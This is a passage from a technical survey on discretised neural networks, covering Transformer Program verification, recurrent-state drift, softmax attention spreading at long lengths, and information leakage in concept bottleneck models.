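On every task with a perfect score, the average training loss was below 0.001. The failures therefore seem to have started in training, before anyone extracted a program. The network learned all five tasks that have detailed measurements, so those measurements don't show how the gap behaves when training goes badly. Most of the solved tasks are simpler than the ones Lee and colleagues found hardest, so the two sets of results don't show which architecture hardens better.

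Extraction is less direct than for Transformer Programs. A statistical test checks whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent number. Symbolic regression then replaces each feed-forward network with a formula, found by searching for one that fits a set of examples. The result approximates the hard network and may leave out behaviour that doesn't appear in the examples.

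For example, the simplified program for the parity of two bits x and y is x + y − 2xy, which gives exactly 1 when only one bit is 1 and exactly 0 otherwise. But simplification changed the coefficients. With the coefficients printed in the original program, two 1s give about −0.014, which must be rounded to a whole number to get the correct answer, 0.

### An error that sampling missed

A program can also be fully discrete and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues found one such program for the histogram task, which requires counting how many times each value occurs. It answered every sampled test input correctly, but when given seven copies of the value 4, it returned seven 6s instead of seven 7s.

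Lee and colleagues could find the cause of the error because they had the code. An attention head counted the seven copies correctly, but the classifier could only choose labels from 1 to 6 because the training data contained no example with the answer 7.

Random tests can easily miss this kind of error. With six symbols, only six of the 335,922 possible inputs contain seven copies of the same value. A test with 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from this set would miss all six about 96% of the time.

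Lee and colleagues then tested another histogram network, with the same design but a different seed, on every possible input. It failed on 42 inputs, which were all six with seven copies of a value and 36 of the 216 with six copies. The missing label explains only the six failures with seven copies, since 6 was already an available label.

They retrained the network with many more examples of repeated values, which also added the label 7. All five retrained hard networks gave the correct output for all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. This proves the networks correct at those lengths. The check used the hard networks, so the proof applies to an extracted program only if the conversion was faithful.

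The same approach worked poorly for sorting. With ordinary training, the five networks failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible inputs. Adding many examples with repeated values fixed the failures on inputs with six identical values but raised the average to about 48 failures. Lee and colleagues found one network with no failures after about 30 exploratory training runs. Because they tested it on every possible input, its success can't be due to a lucky sample of test inputs, but the search doesn't show that the training method is reliable.

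### What a solver can and cannot prove

Lee and colleagues also used Z3, an SMT solver, to look for errors. An SMT solver works like a SAT solver but can also handle arithmetic, which a Transformer Program needs because its classifier has real-valued weights. The check has three main steps:

1. Software translates the hard network and the rules of the task into logical formulas.
2. The solver searches for an input of a given length on which the network breaks the rules.
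3. If it finds one, the researchers run the extracted program on that input to confirm the error.

The last step guards against false alarms from a faulty translation. If the solver proves that no such input exists, there is nothing to run, so the result depends on a correct translation and complete rules. The formulas for frequency ranking did not check the order of values that occur equally often, so passing the solver's test would not have proved the program correct.

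The solver was also slow. For one double-histogram program, it took about 100 minutes to check inputs with a total length of seven, including a start marker. At length eight, it had not finished after eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors.

Running every input becomes impractical as inputs get longer, because each extra value multiplies the number of possible inputs by six, giving about 470 billion at 15 values. A solver can rule out many inputs at once, but its running time can also grow quickly. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* shows that no algorithm can solve this kind of problem for all transformer encoders in a common theoretical model. With fixed-precision numbers, the problem is solvable in principle but still hard.

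The table shows the results for the best networks that Lee and colleagues obtained on each task, after any changes to training.

| Task | Correct whole answers in sampled tests | Result of further checks |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | No errors with up to seven values |
| Double histogram | 100% | No errors with up to seven values |
| Sorting | 100% | No errors with up to six values |
| Reversal | 99.79% | Reverses 3, 1, 3 as 3, 3, 3 |
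| Brackets of one type | 98.60% | Wrong label for a sequence of 15 brackets |
| Brackets of two types | 96.50% | Errors on sequences of 15 brackets |
| Addition with hints | 84.22% | Gives 107 for 9 + 99 |
| Addition | 76.30% | Gives 31 for 19 + 22 |
| Frequency ranking | 57.60% (soft network) | Errors with as few as two values |

One way to avoid the limit on input length is to check programs written in a simpler language. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for C-RASP, a small programming language that can express many transformer computations. The method connects C-RASP programs to Lustre, a language for systems that process a continuous stream of inputs, so it can use existing software for checking Lustre programs. In principle, such software can prove that a property holds for inputs of any length.

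Kresse and colleagues check logic-gate networks, in which each hard gate is already a Boolean formula, so they don't have to translate a real-valued classifier. Their solver still ran out of time on some small networks. Discrete values make a network easier to describe exactly, but they don't limit the number of cases a proof has to cover.

### Discrete, correct and understood

Lee and colleagues examined two frequency-ranking programs, one from before they changed the training data and one from after. The programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines of Python, and each has 64 attention heads and 32 feed-forward layers. Both give wrong answers, even though every choice in these parts is discrete and anyone can run the code one line at a time.

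For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1. The first program returns 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second position, where the answer should be 3, and separated the effect of one attention head from the rest of the classifier's score:

| Part of the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Effect of the head that counts 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
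| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The head correctly counts four 4s. The classifier then multiplies this count by a different weight for each answer, which lowers the score for 3 much more than the score for 4. Without this term, 3 would have the highest score by about 0.1.

The second program returns 4, 1, 1. In the same position, one of its heads correctly counts two 3s, but the classifier uses this count to lower the score for 3 by 8.129 and raise the score for 1 by 2.142. The new training data increased the program's overall accuracy, but here it replaced one wrong answer with another.

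Although the code describes every step exactly, these traces explain only the final step of each error, not how the program ranks values in general. The same count can also pass into later lookup tables and affect the other scores, so removing the head could change more than the single term in the table.

Even the correct histogram networks are more complicated than their task, which is to count the copies and report the number. One retrained program scores the labels using both the direct count and the sum of the counts at all seven positions. For seven copies of 4, the count is 7 and the sum is 49. The count favours the wrong label, 6, by about 16 points, while the sum favours 7 by about 90. After the classifier adds everything else, label 7 leads by 13 points. The program is correct on this input because several learned weights happen to combine to give the right label, and the exhaustive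 test shows that they do so on every other input in the set.

Friedman and colleagues recognised the problem in their original work, where they describe the larger programs as collections of separate functions that a person can interpret, rather than as single algorithms. For example, one head in a sorting program of about 300 lines selected a 1 at early positions and a 4 at later ones, which made those values more likely answers there. Each rule is easy to read, but a reader must still work out how dozens of them combine.

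Shorter programs are easier to follow, but they may need a different design. Lee and colleagues wrote a two-layer ranking program by hand. The first layer finds where and how often each value occurs, and the second uses a lookup table to produce the ranking. The method is simple to explain, but the table needs roughly Nⱽ entries for sequences of length N with V possible values, or about 118,000 for seven positions and six values.

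### Readable programs from soft transformers

A network can be understandable without being discrete. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers that used ordinary soft attention and were trained without any pressure towards discrete choices. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Their version keeps softmax, so a program can average over many positions.

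The method first rewrites the transformer as a program that tracks every path that information can take through the network. The translation is exact if a simpler linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values in each layer. But the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

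Huang and colleagues then removed every part that had little effect on the output, which left a program of three lines. The first line averages the characters in the string, so "abbc" gives 25% a, 50% b and 25% c. The second turns these shares into scores, and the third makes the prediction. When they trained ten one-layer transformers on the same task with different seeds, all ten led to the same program.

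This program makes its task far clearer than the 2,000-line ranking programs make theirs, even though it uses soft attention. Hard attention that selects one position could not compute the average in a single step.

The drawback is weaker evidence that the program matches the network. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program and the transformer agree on at least 90% of sampled inputs. For comparison, the histogram network with 42 errors was correct on 99.99% of its inputs.

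The method also works only for some transformers. It mostly succeeded on those that stayed accurate on inputs longer than their training examples. These successes include nine of 14 such networks for formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. When the method fails, there may be no short program to find in the network, or the linear replacement for layer normalisation may not work.

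In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) aims to add proofs to this kind of explanation. The method isolates the part of a transformer that handles one task, then turns an explanation of that part into claims that a solver can check for every input in a finite set. One such claim is that the isolated part gives the same result as a proposed function when only a chosen set of output tokens is compared.

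## Tests on longer and unfamiliar inputs

Exhaustive checks of small transformers cover inputs only up to a fixed length, but people often run networks on longer inputs than those used in training. A recurrent network feeds its output back into itself at every step, so small departures from discrete values can build up over a long input. An attention layer divides a fixed total weight among all positions, so the additional positions in a longer input can take weight from the position the network should select.

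### Hidden states that drift

A finite-state machine reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. To recognise strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row, it needs four states. Three of them record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that three in a row have appeared.

Like a state machine, a recurrent network reads one symbol at a time, but it stores what it has read in hidden units with real-numbered values. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, trained small recurrent networks on 100 to 300 strings, with a maximum length of 10 to 20 symbols. The hidden values formed clusters, and the networks moved between them much as a state machine moves between states.

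Zeng and colleagues trained one network on strings of up to 15 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 50. Beyond the training length, its hidden values left their clusters, which gradually merged. The same happened in 14 of 15 networks, and their accuracy dropped substantially on long strings.

A single unit is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose it has to store one bit, and at each step it replaces its value x with sigmoid(H(x − 0.5)), where H is the strength of its connection to itself. The table shows what happens to a stored 1 and a stored 0.

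| Steps | Stored 1, H = 3 | Stored 0, H = 3 | Stored 1, H = 6 | Stored 0, H = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

With H = 3, the two values are still easy to tell apart after five steps, so a test on short strings would not reveal the problem. After 20 steps they differ by only 0.002, which small signals from other units can easily hide. With H = 6, the values settle at 0.93 and 0.07. The unit also corrects errors, so if a disturbance lowers the value from 0.93 to 0.7, it returns to 0.92 in five steps.

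Omlin and Giles (1994) explain in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* that the behaviour changes at a strength of H = 4. Below that strength, every starting value moves towards 0.5, while above it there are two stable values, one high and one low. Neither is exactly 0 or 1, so a network can keep its states apart indefinitely without being strictly discrete.

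### Discrete states during training

Zeng and colleagues first tried to fix the drift by adding a threshold after training, which set each hidden value to 0 or 1 before the next step. In one example, this cut accuracy on the training strings from 100% to 85%, and the results on longer strings were worse. The clusters had formed around values other than 0 and 1, so the threshold moved the network to states it had not learned to use.

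They then applied the threshold during training too. Each hidden unit output 0.8 if its value was at least 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise, while the backward pass used the slope of the sigmoid, an early form of the straight-through estimator. In the journal version, *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (1993), they suggest using the same rule for other networks with hard thresholds.

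A network with four binary units can have at most 16 hidden states, so its states cannot drift as the string gets longer. On the task of recognising strings without three 0s in a row, the trained network used six states. A standard procedure for merging equivalent states reduced these to the correct four-state machine. Training took about 30% more passes through the data than it did for the soft networks.

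A stable network can still have learned the wrong machine, in which case it will apply the wrong rule just as consistently to long strings. In *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, Das and Mozer also object that hard thresholds rule out ordinary gradient descent.

Their alternative, DOLCE, replaces each hidden state with an average of learned cluster centres, weighted by how likely each cluster is to have produced the observed value. Suppose two equally common states have centres at 0 and 1, and the hidden value is 0.8 when it should be 1. If the clusters have a standard deviation of 0.5, the new value is 0.77, so the error grows slightly. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the new value is 0.999.

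DOLCE narrows the clusters as the training error falls, so the states become fully discrete only in the limit of zero error. Das and Mozer tested it on seven small languages, with ten training runs per language and 3,000 new test strings. It made fewer errors overall than networks with no clustering, networks discretised after training and networks with hard thresholds during training. Narrowing the clusters gradually can therefore produce a better machine than using hard thresholds from the start, although hard thresholds give a firmer guarantee of stability.

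### Weights that keep states apart

Omlin and Giles prove that a network with ordinary sigmoid units can imitate any given finite-state machine on strings of any length. They do not train the network. They calculate its weights from the machine's transition table, under these conditions:

- Each state has its own neuron, which must stay above 0.5 when the machine is in that state and below 0.5 otherwise.
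- The weights between these neurons are −H, 0 or +H, in a pattern set by the transitions, and each neuron has a bias of −H/2.
- H is above 4 and large enough that, in the worst case, low signals settle below (1 + 1/H)/(2r) and high signals settle above (3 + 1/H)/4.

Here r is the largest number of states from which one symbol leads to the same next state. It matters because low signals are not exactly zero, and up to r of them can reach the same neuron at once. With r = 10 and H = 12, the two limits are about 0.054 and 0.77, and low signals settle at about 0.004, well below the first. With H = 10, ten low signals can reinforce one another and, in the worst case, rise from 0.007 to 0.88 in four steps, turning on neurons that should be off.

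Omlin and Giles tested the construction on random machines with 10, 100 and 1,000 states. All three networks classified every 1,000-symbol test string correctly once H was slightly above 6. For the 100-state machine, the worst-case proof required H = 13.8. This is higher than the network needed because in a typical random machine only one or two states lead to the same next state on a given symbol. Machines in which many states lead to the same next state needed larger weights.

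The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but Omlin and Giles explicitly do not claim that training can find them. Forcada and Carrasco (2001) point out one obstacle in *Finite-state computation in analog neural networks*, which is that large weights give very small gradients. In the one-unit example with H = 6, a small change near the stable value of 0.93 shrinks to about 40% of its size at each step, so after ten steps it is about 10,000 times smaller. This shrinking removes errors, but it also removes the gradient that training needs to connect a late mistake with an early symbol.

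The theorem also does not apply to networks trained with a penalty on undecided values. *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* (Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues, 2000) gives a more general condition for stability. Each state of the machine has a region of hidden values, and every point in that region must move into the region for the correct next state. A penalty only lowers an average over training strings, so it does not control where the points that those strings do not reach will go.

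A trained network could still meet this condition, and verifying that it did would give a guarantee for strings of any length. A network that failed the test could still be stable, because it may never reach the worst points in a region. The guarantee also assumes that any noise is bounded. Carrasco and colleagues cite a proof that, with Gaussian noise at every step, recurrent networks cannot recognise all the languages that finite-state machines can.

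### When trained states stay stable

Drift is common but not inevitable. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* describes networks with two recurrent layers, trained only on short strings. When tested on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the networks often classified every string correctly.

Noise can make this outcome more likely. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a small amount of noise to each unit's activation function. The noise pushed activations towards the ends of their range, as it did with the messages of Foerster and colleagues. The hidden values then formed clusters with fixed transitions between them, and the networks stayed stable on very long strings. After a random disturbance, a state returned to its original cluster.

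This is some of the best evidence that regularisation alone can produce lasting discrete behaviour. A plausible reason is that training with noise rewards a network for correcting errors as well as for having values near 0 or 1. But the result comes from experiments on simple languages and lacks the worst-case guarantee of the constructed networks.

Another approach builds a finite set of states into the network. In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), the states are learned vectors, and the network computes the probability of moving to each one at every step. To extract a finite-state machine, the researchers repeatedly move the network to its most probable state and count the transitions. They keep only the most frequent next state for each combination of current state and input symbol.

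The extracted machine may therefore omit some of the network's behaviour. If a state and a symbol lead to state A 95 times and state B five times, the machine contains only the transition to A. The split also means the network's next state depends on something other than its current state and the symbol.

In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) tested networks of this kind on tasks including balanced brackets and palindromes. No finite-state machine can do either task for strings of every length, so the networks also need memory outside their finite set of states, and a diagram of those states describes only part of the computation.

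### Attention over more items

Attention can lose its discrete appearance even if no errors build up from step to step. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if the scores stay within a fixed range, softmax must spread its weight as the number of items grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ and the temperature is τ, then for n items:

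weight on any one item ≤ exp(δ/τ)/n

For any fixed δ and τ, this limit falls towards zero as n increases.

They then show that the scores in a common type of transformer do stay within a fixed range. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and softmax attention over the whole input at a temperature above zero. A finite vocabulary bounds the initial values. Continuous layers keep bounded values bounded, and so does attention, because it only averages them. The queries and keys therefore have bounds that do not depend on input length, and so do the scores.

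The length at which this becomes a problem depends on the scores. Suppose one item leads n others by a score of d, the others are tied, and the temperature is 1. The leading item then has this weight:

1/(1 + n × exp(−d))

| Other items | Lead of 5.7 | Lead of 10 | Lead of 14.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.9995 | more than 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.995 | more than 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.9996 |
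| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.996 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

With a lead of 5.7, the weight falls to one half when there are about 300 other items. With a lead of 10, it falls to one half at about 22,000. Each increase of 2.3 in the lead multiplies this number by ten.

Veličković and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores in each attention head. The spread averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. At that length, a head with the average spread can put at most about 7% of its weight on one token, while the head with the largest spread could put 99.8% there. In the larger Gemma 7B, the largest spread was 32.74, enough for a head to put nearly all its weight on one token at any practical length. The theorem's limit eventually affects all these heads,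 but for some of them only at impractical lengths.

Spreading attention is also harmless when a head is supposed to average. It matters for what Veličković and colleagues call sharp functions, whose output depends on a fixed number of items regardless of the input's size. They trained a single attention head on one such function, finding the largest item, using sets of up to 16 items, then tested it on larger sets. Its attention was clearly focused on the largest item at the training size but became nearly uniform as the sets grew.

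#### Changing the temperature

Lowering the temperature to zero would make the head select one item at any length, but the wrong item might have the highest score. Softmax would then still give the correct item some weight, whereas argmax would discard it.

Veličković and colleagues instead lower the temperature according to the entropy of the attention weights. They took examples in which the correct item did not have the top score, found the temperatures that gave that item the most weight, and fitted a formula to them. The formula gives a temperature of about 0.79 at an entropy of 1 and about 0.48 at an entropy of 2, and it never raises the temperature above 1. The table shows the accuracy of the same trained heads with and without the temperature change, averaged over ten training runs.

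| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The improvement is consistent on larger sets but never more than about four percentage points. Spreading may not be the only cause of the decline. When more items come from the same range, the largest and second largest are usually closer together, so the head is more likely to rank them wrongly, and lowering the temperature cannot correct a wrong ranking.

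In a second experiment, Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on 30 algorithmic tasks. Adding the formula only after training did not work well, partly because a number can take up several tokens and the head may need to attend to all of them. Using it in both fine-tuning and inference let the model learn scores suited to the sharper attention, and results improved on nearly all the tasks.

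"Softmax Is Not Enough (for Sharp Out-of-Distribution)" describes adaptive temperature as an ad hoc remedy, and its theorem still applies when that remedy is used. The theorem does not apply to hard attention, as in hardened Transformer Programs, because the temperature there is effectively zero. Hard attention can still select the wrong position.

#### Attention that becomes too sharp

Unfamiliar inputs can also make attention more discrete than it was in training. *SSA* (2025) describes how softmax puts almost all its weight on one token, even one irrelevant to the task, when an input value is much larger than the others and than those seen in training.

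In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top item had a weight of 0.67. If larger inputs multiply those scores by ten, its weight rises to 0.99995, and a head that combined three items in training now effectively uses one. This is consistent with the result of Veličković and colleagues, who hold the range of scores fixed and increase the number of items. Attention spreads out when the score differences are too small to offset the added items, and it collapses onto one item when those differences become large enough. The sharpness of attention on training data is therefore not enough to predict either failure.

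### Simplified versions that stop matching

Sometimes researchers leave the network soft and simplify it only to explain it. In their comparison of soft and strict attention on nested brackets, Friedman and colleagues also simplified transformers by clustering their internal vectors or keeping only the main directions in which these vectors vary. Clustering replaces each vector with one of a finite set, much like a codebook lookup added after training.

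Friedman and colleagues tested the simplified versions on brackets and code completion. The simplified versions matched the original models more closely on familiar data than on several tests that required systematic generalisation. They sometimes failed on new inputs that the originals handled correctly, and sometimes did better than the originals. A researcher relying on a simplified version could therefore underestimate or overestimate the original, and it is hard to predict which without running both on the new data.

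One reason is that a simplification can keep the features that dominate familiar data and lose others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two main directions in its internal vectors, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions. If the test data rarely required the hard feature, the two-direction version would look faithful to the full network.

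### Noise that helped on new tasks

Soft training towards discrete values can also greatly improve performance on unfamiliar inputs. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) trained a network called the Neural Language Interpreter to infer a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The network's inductor writes the program as a series of tokens from a learned vocabulary of 512, and its interpreter carries them out one at a time. Both use Gumbel-softmax, with temperatures that fall to 0.5 during training.

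In one test, the network learned to shift sequences to the left by one to five places and then had to shift them by six to ten. It had learned one token for a shift of one place and another for a shift of two. To shift a sequence by eight places, it used the first token four times and the second twice. In a second test, the network learned long shifts and then had to make short ones. A third test required combinations of operations that the network had seen only separately.

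The full system scored 99%, 100% and 91% on these three tests. Macfarlane and colleagues then removed parts of it and measured the average accuracy on unfamiliar tasks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 97% |
| No Gumbel noise in the inductor | 76% |
| No skip token, which lets a program leave a step unused | 24% |
| No Gumbel noise in the interpreter | 5% |

The large effect in the interpreter fits the results on recurrent networks. The interpreter feeds its output back in after each token, so it has to handle intermediate results from new combinations of steps. Noise makes small differences between mixtures unreliable, which may have led the network to keep intermediate results close to values that later steps could use.

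Noise was not sufficient on its own, as a comparison model with a Gumbel-softmax program but no step-by-step interpreter scored 20% or less on all three tests. The full network also needed to search for a better program at test time, using gradient descent on the program while the network's parameters stayed fixed. Without that search, it scored 0%, 0% and 17%. When annealing lowered the temperatures over 1,000 training steps, the network failed even on familiar shifts, while schedules of 10,000 steps or more gave perfect accuracy on them.

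These results support the idea that regularisation improves generalisation, but they do not measure whether the programs still work after hardening. Macfarlane and colleagues ran the soft program after the search because sampling a hard one could have changed the program's behaviour. A final temperature of 0.5 does not guarantee that the soft and hard programs are close. At that temperature and without noise, a token scoring 3 above 511 tied alternatives would get a weight of only 0.44.

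## Measurements of information hidden in near-discrete values

A value close to 0 or 1 can look like a "no" or "yes" but still carry more information in its exact size. Leakage is the information a soft value carries beyond the discrete label it is supposed to represent.

Suppose one value in a network is meant to encode whether an animal in a photograph has stripes. The value is 0.002 for cats without stripes and 0.008 for dogs without stripes, and anyone reading it would interpret both as "no stripes". But a later layer that multiplies the value by 1,000 gets 2 for the cats and 8 for the dogs, so the network can use the stripe value to distinguish cats from dogs.

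### How much fits near 0 and 1

Suppose training keeps a value within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and later layers can read it in steps of 0.001. The value then has ten readable levels near 0 and ten near 1, so it can carry log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. One bit is the intended yes or no, and the other 3.3 are leakage. Ten such values could leak 33 bits.

Pushing the value closer to 0 or 1 does not reduce the leak if later layers can read it correspondingly more finely. A value within 0.001 of 0 or 1, read in steps of 0.0001, can still leak up to 3.3 bits. The standard 32-bit number format has about 8.4 million values between 0.0039 and 0.0078. A network is unlikely to learn to use them all, but the format allows it.

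Rounding removes the extra 3.3 bits completely, because 0.002 and 0.008 both become 0. Noise removes most of them. With Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 0.01, the position of a value within a range of 0.01 can carry at most this much:

½ log₂(1 + 0.005²/0.01²) ≈ 0.16 bits

A value confined to that range can have a standard deviation of at most 0.005. The same noise almost never turns a yes into a no. But if later layers can average 100 independently noisy copies, the noise shrinks to 0.001 and the limit rises to about 2.3 bits. The limit disappears if developers add noise only during training, as Foerster and colleagues did with their messages, although later layers then have little chance to learn to read the exact sizes.

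### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied leakage mostly in concept bottleneck models, named after the paper *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In these models, an encoder predicts named concepts from the input, such as whether an X-ray shows bone spurs. A second network, the head, uses only these concept values to predict the answer, such as the severity of arthritis. A doctor who sees that a concept is wrong can correct it, and the head will recalculate the answer.

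The head of a soft model receives each concept as a probability between 0 and 1, while the head of a hard model receives exactly 0 or 1. In a logit model, the head receives the score that a sigmoid would turn into a probability. Every score above 4.6 gives a probability above 0.99, so two concepts with nearly equal probabilities can have very different scores.

Developers can train the two parts in three ways:

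- Independent training teaches the encoder to predict the true concepts and separately teaches the head to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- Sequential training teaches the encoder first, then trains the head on the encoder's predictions.
- Joint training teaches both at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times a concept loss, which measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones.

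The true labels are usually 0 or 1, so the concept loss pushes values towards 0 or 1 without forcing them to be discrete. The parameter λ sets the strength of this loss.

### Early evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts. They then trained models with only one concept each and compared them with an "oracle", a head that received the concept's true value. The table shows the average size of the errors (root mean square error) for the tenth concept and for all ten together.

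| Model | Tenth concept only | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and far better than that concept's true value allows, so it must have used the value to carry other information about the X-ray. The other two models stayed close to the oracle with one concept, which suggested that separate training might prevent leakage.

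A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that information can leak under sequential training too. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always 0. The true values therefore contained no information about the answer, and a head that received them had 50% accuracy, no better than chance. A head that received the predicted probabilities reached 69%.

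Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a predicted probability depends on how far the input is from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and this resemblance helps separate odd digits from even ones. The encoder did not need to be trained on the task for its outputs to be useful.

In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two of them. The metric was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, with ties counting as half. A predictor given only the true values of the two labelled concepts would tie a "yes" and a "no" example a quarter of the time and otherwise rank them correctly, so its best possible AUC is 0.875. The jointly trained soft model reached 0.999, so it must have passed information about the third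 concept through the other two.

Giving the model a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not consistently learn that concept. Training the concept values to be uncorrelated did not solve it either, since uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

Rounding worked better in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), which used artificial datasets whose concepts contain no information about the answer. Soft models were still highly accurate, while hard models fell to about 50%, as they should. The researchers also tried averaging the predictions from repeated passes with random units switched off. Some leakage returned when they averaged soft values, but not when they rounded each prediction before averaging.

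Rounding limits only how much information each value can carry, so a model with 20 hard concepts can still pass on up to 20 bits. Wrong concept predictions can also follow a pattern that helps the head. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless, random hard concepts captured a surprising amount of information about images of digits.

### Two scores for leakage

To measure leakage directly, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, used mutual information. The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b, and the entropy H(b) is the number needed to know b completely. For a true concept c, its predicted value ĉ and the answer y, their concepts-task leakage score is:

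CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)]/H(y))

The score measures how much more the predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. Suppose the answer is "c₁ or c₂", and the two concepts are independent and each true half the time. The answer then has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the true c₁ reveals 0.31 bits, or 38% of it. If the predicted c₁ revealed the answer completely, its score would be 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

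Interconcept leakage is extra information that concepts carry about each other. For concepts i and j, the score is:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Both scores are averages over concepts or pairs of concepts. They can miss information that appears only when the head combines several values. A concept that loses some of its own meaning while gaining other information can also get a low score, because the two changes partly cancel.

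Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on three artificial datasets, as well as on photographs of birds and images of skin lesions. For hard models, both scores were close to zero, as they should be. For soft and logit models, they compared the scores with the accuracy a model loses through leakage when someone corrects all its concepts. The correlation between this loss and the concepts-task leakage score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across datasets. The interconcept leakage score was usually a weaker predictor.

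Some pairs of models had almost identical accuracy but very different leakage. The last column of the table is the accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts minus the model's accuracy after all its concepts are corrected.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
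| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0 points |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 67.4 points |

The last row also measures the discretisation gap. The model already had essentially every concept on the correct side of 0.5, so replacing its values with the true ones was almost the same as rounding them. Doing so reduced its task accuracy from 100% to about 33%. Neither the concept accuracy nor the original task accuracy indicated that this would happen.

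#### Stronger concept supervision

As Parisini and colleagues increased the supervision weight λ, leakage fell to a minimum above zero for each type of model. This minimum was higher for logit models than for soft ones. Very strong supervision caused other problems. On TabularToy, with λ at 10, 20 or 50, only three of five training runs reached a task accuracy above 90%. On 3dshapes, leakage in soft models rose again to well above its minimum.

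Supervision was also less effective when the concepts could not fully determine the answer. Removing some concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear head for a task that required a more complex rule increased it in 7 of 9. In both cases, putting the missing information into the concept values could improve the model's predictions.

Leakage can also move to a part of the model that people are not checking. Concept embedding models predict a probability for each concept but give the head a vector. When Parisini and colleagues strengthened the supervision, the probabilities leaked less, but the vectors carried more information about other concepts, which a check of the probabilities alone would miss.

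### Leakage given the true concepts

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a single measure for all the concepts together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

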